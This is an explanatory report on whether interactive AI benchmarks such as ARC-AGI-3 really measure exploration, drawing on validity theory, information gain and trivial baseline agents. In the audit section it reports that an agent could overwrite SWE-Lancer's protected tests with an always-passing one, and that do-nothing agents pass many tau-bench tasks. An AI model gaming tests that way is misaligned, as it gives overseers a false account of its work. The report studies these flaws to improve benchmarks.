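# Do interactive AI benchmarks measure exploration? How to test whether a score means what it claims

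## What an exploration benchmark claims, and what construct validity asks of it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule that turns performance on them into a number. Researchers use these numbers to compare systems, companies quote them when they release a new model, and the public takes them as a sign of how fast the field is moving. Most older benchmarks are static, meaning the system gets a question and returns an answer. An interactive benchmark lets the system act in a small world and shows it what each action did. Some interactive benchmarks also withhold the instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and even the goal. Their designers present the score as a measure of exploration.

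Exploration here means choosing actions for what they reveal about hidden rules or goals, and then using what they reveal. Someone who presses the buttons on an unfamiliar remote control one at a time and watches the television is exploring. Someone who already owns the same model is not, and neither is a toddler who mashes the buttons until the right channel happens to appear. All three end up on the same channel, so a test that recorded only the channel would give them the same result. Whether a given benchmark can separate exploration from prior knowledge and luck is a question about evidence, and psychologists have worked on similar questions since the 1950s.

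### The vocabulary, through one game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a collection of puzzle-like computer games for testing AI systems. One game is publicly identified only as ls20, because its longer name might give away the goal. The game is the environment, and whatever plays it is the agent. Each turn, the agent receives an observation. According to the Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, or a short sequence of such grids when something on the screen moves. The agent replies with one action, and the game then waits for the next. There are at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Each game offers only some of them, and nobody tells the agent what the keys do. Only moves sent to the game count as actions, so reasoning and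 tool calls inside the model do not.

A game consists of levels, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. A level ends when the agent reaches the winning condition, which it also has to work out. The first level of ls20 gives the player three lives. An episode is one run through a game, from the first grid until the agent wins, loses or runs out of actions. The score compares the number of actions the agent took on each level with a human baseline for first-time play, so an agent that takes unnecessary actions loses credit even if it wins.

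A language model needs software, called a harness, to pass it observations, keep its memory and carry out its actions. Harnesses range from a few lines of code to elaborate systems that summarise the history of play and write programs to analyse it. For its official leaderboard, the Foundation keeps the harness as simple as it can. Every model gets the same short prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and no extra tools.

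The games come in three sets. The public set has 25 games that anyone can play. The semi-private set has 55, for testing models that companies offer only through a remote connection (an API), which carries a small risk that the games leak. The fully private set has another 55, which the Foundation reserves for its prize competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, and the Foundation does not allow public-set scores on the official leaderboard. But outsiders can inspect only the public games, and a 2026 paper claims that an agent can win all 25 of them without exploring.

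The Foundation writes that agents "must explore, infer goals, build internal models of environment dynamics, and plan", and treats these as four components of what it calls agentic intelligence. Exploration is getting information by acting, since the information is rarely provided. Modelling is using the observations to learn how the game works well enough to predict what will happen next. Goal-setting is deciding what to aim for without instructions. Planning and execution cover finding a route to the goal and correcting course along the way.

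The word "must" makes this a claim of necessity about the games as well as the agents. If it is true of a game, an agent cannot complete that game without the four abilities. ARC-AGI-3 also gives one score for all four, so an agent that explores very well but plans badly may get the same score as one that plans very well but explores badly. Even if ARC-AGI-3 is an excellent test of the four abilities together, it doesn't follow that its score measures exploration.

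### Reading a score as a chain of inferences

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what investigators should check about a test before anyone publishes it. If a test is meant to predict who will pass a course, investigators can compare its predictions with who passes. Tests of anxiety or intelligence were harder to check because no outside measure fully defines those attributes. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for these cases, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) works out what it involves. The paper defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after. Exploration is a construct in this sense, with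 agents in place of people.

In their main example, scores on a hypothetical test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed an exam. If the tester reports only this correlation, there is nothing to dispute. The problem arises once the tester says that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over exams. Other findings then become relevant. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety interpretation. It hardly correlates with vocational aims or social class, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

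Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. On this view, anyone who calls ARC-AGI-3 valid must also say which interpretation of its scores they mean, because one may be valid and another invalid for the same games and runs.

A tester still has to decide which evidence to collect. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained at length how to gather each kind of evidence but hardly explained how to choose among them. He proposed writing the interpretation down as an argument, a chain or network of inferences from the score to a conclusion or a decision, with the assumptions behind each inference stated. His example is an algebra test that sorts students into calculus or a remedial course. Even this argument needs assumptions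 that few people would think to state, such as that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra.

The Foundation does not set out its case in this form, but the argument from an ARC-AGI-3 score to a conclusion about exploration would run roughly as follows:

1. The number reflects what happened in the games. The agent really completed the levels marked as complete, in the number of actions recorded.
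2. The games in the set stand in for the much larger collection of games that the designers could have built to the same rules.
3. The agent did well because it explored. It took some actions to learn how the game works, and its later actions depended on what it had learned.
4. An agent that explores well in these games will explore well in other unfamiliar settings.
5. The score is therefore a good reason to do something: buy the system, say, or announce that the field has advanced.

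Four of these steps match what *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, calls scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. Step 3 is an explanation, a kind of inference that Kane also lists. The word "exploration" is justified only if step 3 holds, and even good evidence for the other steps does not support it. A flawless game engine secures step 1, and a thousand more games would help with step 2, but the agents could still be winning by some means other than exploration.

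Kane advises concentrating on the most doubtful assumptions, which for an exploration benchmark are in step 3. Messick likewise calls for evidence that test-takers actually use the processes a test is supposed to sample, and he suggests asking people to think aloud or timing the segments of a task. With agents, we have a complete record of every action, a fuller record than most psychologists have had of their test-takers. Kane also warns that validity arguments can be plausible but never certain.

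### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick names two threats to construct validity and holds that both are present in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test covers too little of the construct. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct.

ARC-AGI-3 is an example of thin coverage. Its games don't change while the agent thinks, and some let it undo a move. Much exploration is less forgiving. A chemist with one gram of a sample cannot undo a probe, meaning an action taken to learn something rather than to make progress, and a patient's condition changes while a doctor waits for test results. The game ls20 does penalize careless moves somewhat, since the agent has only three lives. Even so, a high score on such games would be weak evidence of how well an agent explores when probes use up scarce resources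 or when the world changes on its own.

Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Messick calls it irrelevant easiness when something in the task lets people succeed without the ability being tested. In the summer of 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation ran a preview competition on six games, three of them hidden from the entrants. The winner, a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. The runner-up, at 6.71%, built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions connecting them. The Foundation describes both as searching through as many actions as possible to hit on a winning combination by chance. On this account, the two beat every other entrant without having to work out what a game was about.

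Irrelevant difficulty is the reverse case, where people who have the ability do badly because of something else the task demands. A history of 64-by-64 grids quickly reaches the limit of how much text a language model can take in at once. An agent could choose excellent probes and then lose the results before using them. Its low score would reflect its memory rather than its ability to explore.

What counts as irrelevant is often contentious, as Messick admits. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, differences in planning are part of what ARC-AGI-3 should pick up if its score is read as a measure of agentic intelligence, but they are contamination if it is read as a measure of exploration. Much of the disagreement over what such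 benchmarks measure seems to come from switching between these two readings.

### What other tests can reveal

One classical way to check whether a test measures the intended construct is to compare it with other tests. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different abilities. A new exploration benchmark needs both, so it should rank agents much as other exploration tests do without simply reproducing the ranking from, say, a general knowledge quiz.

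Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tried this on 56 benchmarks, which they ran on 53 models and grouped by the concept each benchmark names. They dropped eight benchmarks from the main analysis because the scores barely separated the models or depended too much on output formatting. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers reduced format to two categories, graded by another language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept dropped to slightly below zero.

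One of their cases is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. It has items such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than other tests of bias.

These results carry over to exploration only by analogy, because Desai and colleagues left out every task with more than one turn. They also note that a single general ability may raise a model's scores on everything, and they did not correct for it, so some overlap between named abilities may come from the models rather than the tests. An exploration benchmark would have the same ambiguity. If it ranked models almost exactly as a set of written logic puzzles does, we could not tell from the correlation whether good reasoners make good explorers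 or whether the games reward reasoning and the exploring is incidental. Agreement between two exploration benchmarks would not settle this either if both consist of small games on coloured grids, because the shared format could explain the agreement. A more informative comparison would keep the games, the grid and the keys the same, and vary only whether the agent has anything left to find out.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is named after. A keyword search, a language model and 29 expert reviewers selected these from 46,114 papers in the proceedings of six leading conferences, up to 2024. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions were of something whose meaning is contested.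 Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The figures are rough. Two reviewers coded each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The 53.4% is a generous count, since it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The review covers only conference papers, so it would have missed a benchmark that an organisation releases itself, such as ARC-AGI-3.

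One of the eight recommendations that Bean and colleagues draw from the review fits ARC-AGI-3 closely. When a phenomenon has several components, they advise measuring each one separately. In their sample, 61.2% of the benchmarks had a composite target of this kind. The Foundation does well by some of their standards, since it defines its four components and tested each game on ten people, but it does not score the components separately.

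### Is it enough for a score to predict?

A practical reader may not care whether the games measure exploration or something else, as long as the agents with high scores are the ones that cope well with unfamiliar software.

The objection has support in the literature on validity. Cronbach and Meehl accept it for an employer who hires using a test in which applicants manipulate blocks, since the employer cares only about the work that the score predicts. Messick accepts it too, for a test of subject knowledge with heavy reading demands. Those demands make the test a poor measure of subject knowledge, but they don't harm its predictions if the job also requires reading. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, goes further and argues that support for what a score means and support for how people use it are incompatible concerns, which validity theorists have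 confused by calling both "validity".

So a company that wants to choose between two agents can reasonably ignore the construct, provided it has checked that the score predicts performance on the work it cares about. Supporting a predictive claim requires naming an outcome and measuring how well the score correlates with it. The Foundation argues that its benchmarks have predictive power, but its evidence is that scores on the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks rose when reasoning models arrived. This does not show that agents with higher ARC-AGI-3 scores do better at anything else.

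Cronbach and Meehl saw a deeper problem with relying on prediction alone. A counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has measured a correlation, and can do so only through a general idea, such as anxiety, that connects the old situations to the new one. People who read AI benchmarks are nearly always in the same position, because they want to know what the next system will do in a setting that no one has tried. The population of agents also keeps changing. A correlation measured on language models would be no guide to the network that won the preview competition, which was built to take in 64-by-64 grids and presumably could not have opened a text file. To know whether an old correlation still applies, one needs some idea of how the new agent gets its score, which again raises the question of what construct the score reflects.

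### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces validity to two conditions for benchmarks that test agents. Task validity holds when a task is "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". Outcome validity holds when the benchmark records a success if and only if the agent solved the task. In the chain of inferences above, outcome validity belongs to step 1 and task validity to step 3.

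Zhu and colleagues collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won conference awards. They turned the two conditions and a set of standards for honest reporting into a checklist, drawing on these benchmarks, on flaws that other researchers had reported and on their own experience of building benchmarks. Then they used it to audit ten of the open-source benchmarks in the collection. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. The table gives the percentage of applicable checklist items that each benchmark satisfied, as listed on the project's website.

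| Benchmark | What the agent does | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | builds machine-learning models | 90 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Cybench | solves security challenges | 100 | 100 | 69.2 |
| GAIA | answers research questions | 60 | 100 | 53.8 |
| τ-bench | serves customers, using tools | 100 | 50 | 46.2 |
| OSWorld | operates a desktop computer | 80 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
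| SWE-Lancer | does freelance programming jobs | 80 | 50 | 53.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs faults in software | 100 | 50 | 30.8 |
| BIRD | writes database queries | 60 | 50 | 46.2 |
| WebArena | carries out tasks on websites | 40 | 50 | 46.2 |
| KernelBench | writes code for graphics chips | 80 | 0 | 53.8 |

The percentages are a poor guide to how much damage a flaw does. SWE-Lancer satisfies 80% of the items on task validity, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on it without doing any of the work. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could overwrite its contents without the password and swap in a test that always passes. KernelBench checked each program on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data, so it overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld's web browser section,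 13 of 46 tasks had broken because the live websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points.

The paper's two conditions can be hard to tell apart, and the paper itself classifies τ-bench inconsistently. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. The introduction uses this as an example of failed task validity, but the table gives τ-bench a perfect score on task validity and attributes the problem to outcome validity. Either classification is defensible. The tasks in question are impossible requests that the agent should recognise and refuse, and the scoring checks only that the agent changed nothing. One can say that the task was solvable without the ability it was meant to test, or that the recorded success was not a real one.

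In games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the game's code determines when a level is complete, so a recorded win means the agent completed the level, barring bugs or tampering. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about task validity, especially whether an agent could have won the level without exploring.

"If and only if" is arguably too strict for any real task, and no school exam meets it. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark builders who cannot fully meet a condition to document the flaw and estimate how far it shifts the scores. Few readings of a score need both halves of the phrase. Taking a high score as a sign of exploration requires only that no agent without the ability succeeds, which is the "only if" half. That reading can still hold when a benchmark fails some good explorers. The "if" half, that every agent with the ability succeeds, is needed to conclude from a low score that a model cannot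 explore. For ARC-AGI-3 this is the weaker of the two inferences, because the benchmark is designed so that a good explorer who plans badly will lose.

Both halves also come in degrees, which a little probability makes precise. The odds that an agent explores, once it has won a game, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(win | explores) / P(win | does not explore).

If explorers win a hypothetical game 60% of the time and non-explorers win it 2% of the time, a win multiplies the odds that a player is an explorer by 30. A loss multiplies them by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, which is much weaker evidence in the other direction. If non-explorers instead win 30% of the time, a win only doubles the odds. In the ideal case, players win if and only if they explore, so the two winning rates are 100% and 0%, but a benchmark can be useful even when its rates are far from these.

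Winning several games is better evidence of exploration than winning one only to the extent that the games don't share a shortcut. If clicking on every coloured object happens to win twenty games, winning all twenty is little more evidence of exploration than winning one.

Winning is evidence of exploration only if agents that do not explore rarely win. A benchmark's builders can measure how often that happens by running such agents on the benchmark, but they first need a definition of exploration strict enough to identify them.

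## Stating what it means for a task to require exploration

A game requires exploration if no agent, including those nobody has built, could win it without exploring. To determine this, we have to specify what an action reveals and how much that information helps. Statisticians have measured what experiments reveal since the 1950s, and control theorists and computer scientists have studied how much an agent gains by reacting to what it sees.

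### How much a probe reveals

Suppose a game follows one of eight possible rules, and an agent that has just started playing considers them equally likely. Entropy is the standard measure of its uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the agent assigns to rule i. With eight equally likely rules, H is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The agent would need three yes-or-no questions to find the rule if each answer halved the number of remaining rules.

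A probe can have several results, and each would leave the agent with a different entropy. The probe's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy afterwards, with each result weighted by its probability. Lindley (1956) introduced this way of valuing experiments in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, drawing on Claude Shannon's work.

Take a probe that has one result under four of the rules and a different result under the other four. Four rules remain either way, with an entropy of 2 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. Now take a probe that singles out one rule, such as testing whether the up key opens the door. With probability 1/8 the door opens and the agent gains all 3 bits. Otherwise seven rules remain and it gains log₂(8/7), about 0.19 bits. The expected gain is

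(1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.193) ≈ 0.54 bits.

A probe with two possible results can do no better than an even split. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, use the same arithmetic to grade language models on a form of Twenty Questions with up to 300 candidates. They point out that asking the most informative question at every turn is a good local rule but isn't always the fastest strategy over a whole game, so they also compute the best possible strategy and compare the models with it.

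Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* that the gains over a run add up to the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. The expected gain is never negative if the agent updates its beliefs correctly, but a single result can leave it less certain. Someone who is 90% sure that the up key opens the door has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If a surprising result lowers her confidence to 50%, she has 1 bit of uncertainty, even though she has learned something.

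All of this assumes a list of possible rules. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, warned that such measures depend on the list being correct, which may be their main weakness. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't give players a list. If a player's own list leaves out the true rule, a probe calculated to provide 1 bit of information may only make the player more confident in a wrong rule. Any figure in bits for a game therefore needs to come with the list of rules the agent was assumed to be choosing among.

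Bits also don't measure usefulness. Lindley applied his measure to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An agent can gain many bits about the pattern in a game's background without getting any closer to winning. Dutta and colleagues instead value an observation by how much it improves the agent's best final decision. That value equals the information gain only when the agent's decision is to state probabilities, scored with a logarithmic penalty.

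### What feedback is worth

The value of feedback is the best expected score of an agent that can use what it observes, minus the best expected score of an agent that fixes all its actions after the first observation. Its unit is points rather than bits.

A machine has eight buttons, one of which wins. Each is equally likely to be the winner, and pressing a wrong one does nothing. The agent can also use an action to scan any group of buttons, and a lamp lights up if the winner is among them. With four actions, an agent that watches the lamp always wins. It scans four buttons to learn which half holds the winner, scans twice more to narrow that half to one button, and presses it. An agent with a fixed list of actions can't respond to the lamp, so it does best to press four different buttons, which wins half the time. The value of feedback is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

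With eight actions, the fixed list can include every button, so it always wins. Feedback then can't improve the result, even though the machine, the hidden winner and the scanner haven't changed.

| Actions allowed | Best chance of winning with feedback | Best chance with a fixed list | Value of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
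| 5 | 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| 6 | 1 | 6/8 | 2/8 |
| 7 | 1 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Feedback also doesn't help when the agent has very few actions. With two actions, an agent that scans and then presses wins a quarter of the time, the same as an agent that presses twice blindly, even though the scan provides one bit of information. So whether this machine requires exploration depends on how many actions the agent gets.

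Computer scientists usually compare the two kinds of agent by a ratio called the adaptivity gap. It is never below 1 because, as *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) points out, an agent that can react to what it sees can also ignore it and follow a fixed plan. The gap depends on the budget in the same way. *Better Bounds on the Adaptivity Gap of Influence Maximization under Full-adoption Feedback* (2020), which studies whom to recruit first so that something spreads through a network, sets aside as trivial the cases where the budget covers only one recruit or everybody.

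On the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, the ARC Prize Foundation stops a run when the model has used five times the human baseline number of actions for a level. If people need 20 actions for a level, a model gets 100. Allowing a million actions would make it a different task, so an agent that can win without exploring under that limit doesn't show that the level can be won without exploring in 100.

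Designers can also make blind play unlikely to succeed by adding possibilities. With 1,024 buttons and 11 actions, an agent that scans ten times and then presses always wins, while one that presses 11 buttons blindly wins about 1% of the time. If every agent either scans perfectly or presses blindly, a win on this machine multiplies the odds that the agent used the scanner by 93, compared with 2 on the eight-button machine with four actions.

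### Three conditions

Even a large value of feedback doesn't establish that a task requires exploration, because feedback can be useful for other reasons. Three things have to be true:

1. Later observations matter. An agent that uses them can outscore every agent that fixes its actions after the first one.
2. Uncertainty about the rules or the goal matters. The agent has something to find out about how the game works, and does not merely react to a changing state.
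3. The choice of probes matters. What the agent learns depends on which actions it takes.

A task can satisfy any two of these and fail the third. The eight-button machine with two actions has a hidden rule, and a scan reveals more than a press, but the agent has no time to use the result, so later observations don't change its chances of success.

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 474 games in which only the uncertainty about rules is missing. The model has to find a hidden object, such as a sequence or a graph, by making queries. Feedback is essential and some queries are much better than others, but the model gets the full rules and the objective at the start. A more extreme case is a Stanford University exercise about a chess player, Alice, who chooses between aggressive and defensive play for each game of a match. She knows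 the odds for both styles. If she can see the standings, she can play defensively when she is ahead, so later observations may help her even though she learns nothing about chess or her opponent.

Mathematically, the winning button is just a hidden state, since anyone can write an unknown rule as an unobserved part of the state. A practical way to tell a rule from a hidden state is to ask whether the knowledge carries over. If the same button wins next time, or a later level uses the same mechanism, the agent has learned a rule.

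We can remove only the choice of probes by having the scanner run by itself. After each of the agent's first three actions, whatever they are, the machine halves the group that contains the winner and shows which half to keep. With four actions, an agent that watches always wins and an agent with a fixed list wins half the time, so the value of feedback is 1/2, as before. We therefore can't tell from that number whether the agent had to choose its own probes. Control theorists use the term "dual effect" for the opposite situation, where a decision affects both the objective and what the decision-maker observes. Carpentier, in lecture notes on stochastic optimisation, describes it as a source of huge complexity.

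The choice of probes can matter because some reveal more than others, or because the agent has to see one result before it can choose the next probe well. On the original eight-button machine, the agent can choose every scan in advance. Scanning buttons 1 to 4, then 1, 2, 5 and 6, then 1, 3, 5 and 7 always identifies the winner, because each button produces a different pattern of lamp signals. Only the final press has to depend on the results. Slides from the University of Liège include a similar example, a guessing game called "sixty-three", in which six fixed questions determine the binary digits of a number.

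Other tasks instead involve finding a hidden threshold. Suppose a bridge collapses above some unknown weight, and each test on a model of the bridge tries one weight. Someone who sees each result before choosing the next test can halve the range every time and needs about log₂ n tests for n possible weights. Someone who has to order all the tests in advance needs a number of tests proportional to n. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, construct a hidden-threshold problem in which the cost of the best fixed plan exceeds that of the best one that adapts to results by a factor that grows at least as fast as n/log n. Scores on a benchmark with games of this kind depend much more on deciding what to test next.

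The three conditions also have to hold for the same observations. Suppose feedback in a game helps the agent dodge moving obstacles, but the hidden rule takes longer to discover than the budget allows. Each condition holds for something in the game, yet exploring would not help. The definition therefore has to be stricter. A task requires exploration, within a given budget, to the extent that the best agent that chooses probes and learns the rules from them outscores every agent that doesn't, including agents that react freely to whatever is on the screen.

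### Luck, recall and the first screen

This comparison already accounts for luck, since a blind agent's expected score is its rate of lucky wins. But we can't tell from an average whether a particular win was lucky. The Foundation accepts that an agent acting at random will sometimes complete a game's first level, which is there to teach the player how the game works. We learn little about an agent from a win on such a level, even if blind play can't complete the later ones.

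Recall raises a more awkward problem for the definition. If button 6 always wins, a fixed list containing only that press also always wins, so the value of feedback is zero. The same is true of any game that responds in the same way to the same actions. The Foundation checks that it can replay recorded wins on its games, so each game has a fixed list of actions that wins. But a newcomer can't know that list, so the value of feedback is meaningful only if the expected score is an average over all the games that, as far as a newcomer can tell, could follow the first screen. In the button example, there are eight such games, one for each button that could win. For ARC-AGI-3, nobody has written down the set, and people who assume different sets could reasonably disagree about whether a game requires exploration.

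A game can therefore require exploration from one agent but not from another, depending on what each already knows. A designer can try to make prior knowledge useless. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with two artificial worlds, tries to do this by giving every system a partly false manual. One world is a small programming language whose interpreter silently alters every whole number in a program, so the command to print 100 prints 127. A system that relies on the manual or on its knowledge of other languages gets the answer wrong.

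An agent may also infer what to do from the first screen. If seven buttons are grey and one is red, pressing the red one is a sensible guess, and an agent that wins this way has reasoned well without exploring. This is why the fixed list in the definition starts after the first observation.

In Bania's *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), fixed plans use no measurements, not even the first observation. In his simplest example, a controller gets one noisy reading of a position and makes one correction to bring it to zero. When the noise and the position have equal variance, using the reading halves the expected squared error. Bania counts this as a gain from feedback. Under the definition here the gain is zero, because the only reading is the first observation, which a fixed plan can already use.

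His main theorem is still useful. It sets an upper limit on a strategy's advantage over the best fixed plan. The limit depends on the mutual information between the strategy's actions and the path the system takes. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, the limit is also zero, which means that an agent whose actions don't depend on what it observed cannot do better than the best fixed plan. But actions can depend heavily on observations and still give no advantage, as when the agent with two actions uses the scanner.

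### Is systematic search exploration?

An agent that works through every option in order is the hardest case to classify, because it does gather information. In the submarine game, which the Liège slides take from a textbook by MacKay, a submarine hides in one square of an eight-by-eight grid, and the player shoots at one square at a time. Finding it provides 6 bits of information. The first shot has an expected gain of only 0.12 bits, and a miss yields about 0.02. After 32 misses the player has gained exactly 1 bit in total, and the shot that hits provides the rest, as *Using Information Entropy To Make Choices / Choose Experiments* (2025) explains with smaller grids. The player always ends up with all 6 bits, after 32.5 shots on average.

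In the submarine game, searching row by row is optimal because every untried square is as informative as any other. If the player could instead ask whether the submarine is in the upper half of the grid, shooting at single squares would be wasteful. Whether a systematic search is inefficient therefore depends on which other probes are available, and it would be wrong to dismiss every such search as brute force.

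The argument against calling it exploration is that the agent doesn't choose its actions for the information they reveal. A program that presses buttons 1 to 8 in order would do the same if the screen were blank. The record of its run contains information, but the only result the program uses is the win.

A search agent that records the states it has reached has a stronger claim to be exploring. It uses its observations to avoid repeating itself and to return to places where it has untried actions, and it would do worse without them. But it doesn't learn why an action had the effect it did, so when a new level rearranges the same objects, its record is useless and it has to start searching again. It seems fairest to say that such an agent explores the states of a game but not its rules. Since the claims made for exploration benchmarks are about rules and goals, a win by search should count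 against those claims, even if the search was clever.

The Foundation takes a slightly different position, treating blind trial of many options as a less intelligent form of exploration and counting actions to penalise it. That works if search is merely inefficient exploration and takes many more actions than the human baseline. It doesn't work on a level with so few states that an agent can search them all within a normal number of actions. An agent that does this scores well, and its score doesn't show that it learned nothing it could use elsewhere.

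### Three definitions in use

Benchmark builders don't all mean the same thing by exploration, and the Foundation uses the word in two ways. In its list of four components, exploration means only gathering information. Its explanation of scoring divides actions into exploration, which covers learning both the mechanics and the goal, and execution, which means carrying out a strategy. This second sense of exploration includes much of what the list calls modelling and goal-setting. The score counts both kinds of action together, which avoids having to classify them. Classifying them would often be impossible, since pressing an untried button may both test an idea and win the level.

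Zhang and colleagues split exploration into choosing probes, reporting the rules discovered and using them. In ExplorationBench, a system spends four rounds choosing programs or proofs to test. After each round, it states the rules it believes hold and tries to solve 70 new tasks without access to the environment. The researchers report each part separately, but the main score is accuracy on the new tasks, which doesn't take into account the stated rules or the number of probes.

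In *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025), an agent controls a simulated robot that builds structures from blocks. The agent sees the target structure and can practise for as many episodes as it likes. The paper distinguishes exploration through actual interaction, where the agent tries things out to learn how the blocks behave, from "exploration in thoughts", where it searches for a plan. That search can be hard even for an agent with a perfect model of the world.

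One of their tasks is to build a T from one cube with two cubes side by side on top. In the obvious construction, the centre of each upper cube is exactly above an edge of the lower cube, so the T falls over. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 0.71 of a side length from its centre, while the centres of the upper cubes are only 0.5 away.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to find | What counts as exploration | What the main score rewards |
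|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | the rules and the goal | getting information by acting | completing levels in few actions |
| ExplorationBench | the true rules behind a partly false manual | choosing probes, reporting rules and using them | solving new tasks after probing has ended |
| BuilderBench | how blocks behave, and a plan that works | trial and error, and searching for a plan | building the target structure |

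An agent that already knows the physics of blocks gains no information about the world by solving the T. It only has to work out the consequences of what it knows. Lindley's measure of information gain doesn't count this kind of progress because it assumes a reasoner who sees all consequences at once. The Foundation would presumably call it planning, and it isn't exploration as this report uses the term either.

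Ghugare and colleagues still have a reason to group thought and real actions together, since each can replace the other. For example, an agent that can't work out whether a tower will stand can build it and see. A log that shows few probes may therefore come from an agent that is bad at experimenting or from one that didn't need to.

Both definitions include choosing informative actions, but some agents would be classified differently under each. An agent might pick excellent probes and state every rule correctly, but be unable to write a working program with those rules. It would be a good explorer with some other weakness under the Foundation's list of components. It would have succeeded at two parts of exploration in ExplorationBench and failed at the one that determines its score. A company could truthfully report that this model explores well or badly, depending on which definition it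 used.

Even tasks that share a definition of exploration may not measure the same ability. Zhang and colleagues tested the same ten systems in both of their worlds, using the same protocol and three-part definition, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.35. Ten systems are too few to settle the matter, but the result gives reason to doubt that a score from one family of games will predict how well an agent explores in another.

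## Running random, constant-action and search agents

A game requires exploration only if the best explorer outscores every agent that doesn't explore. Nobody can run every such agent, but a few very simple ones are easy to run. If one of them wins a level within the budget, that level can be won without exploring. It makes sense to start with an agent that does nothing, then try agents that repeat one action, act at random, try every short sequence of actions, or search through the game's states. A failure is much weaker evidence than a win, because it rules out only one way of winning without exploration.

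### Doing nothing

An ARC-AGI-3 game waits for the agent's next action, so an agent that does nothing can't win. Running this agent is more useful on benchmarks that compare the final state of a database or computer with an expected state. If it passes a task, that task gives credit for leaving the state unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues found that the do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, passed 35% of the airline tasks. Repeating the test doesn't expose the problem, because the do-nothing agent gets the same result every time and still scores 38% when a task counts only if the agent passes it several times in a row. A second trivial agent, which prints all the data it can reach, passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because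 some tasks check only that the reply contains certain text.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks (4.3%), slightly below Zhu and colleagues' 6%. It also reports that corrupting one database change in a recorded passing run reduced the score to zero, so the scoring does work on tasks that require such changes. The problem is with tasks that require no reply and whose correct outcome is an unchanged database, since an empty run meets both conditions.

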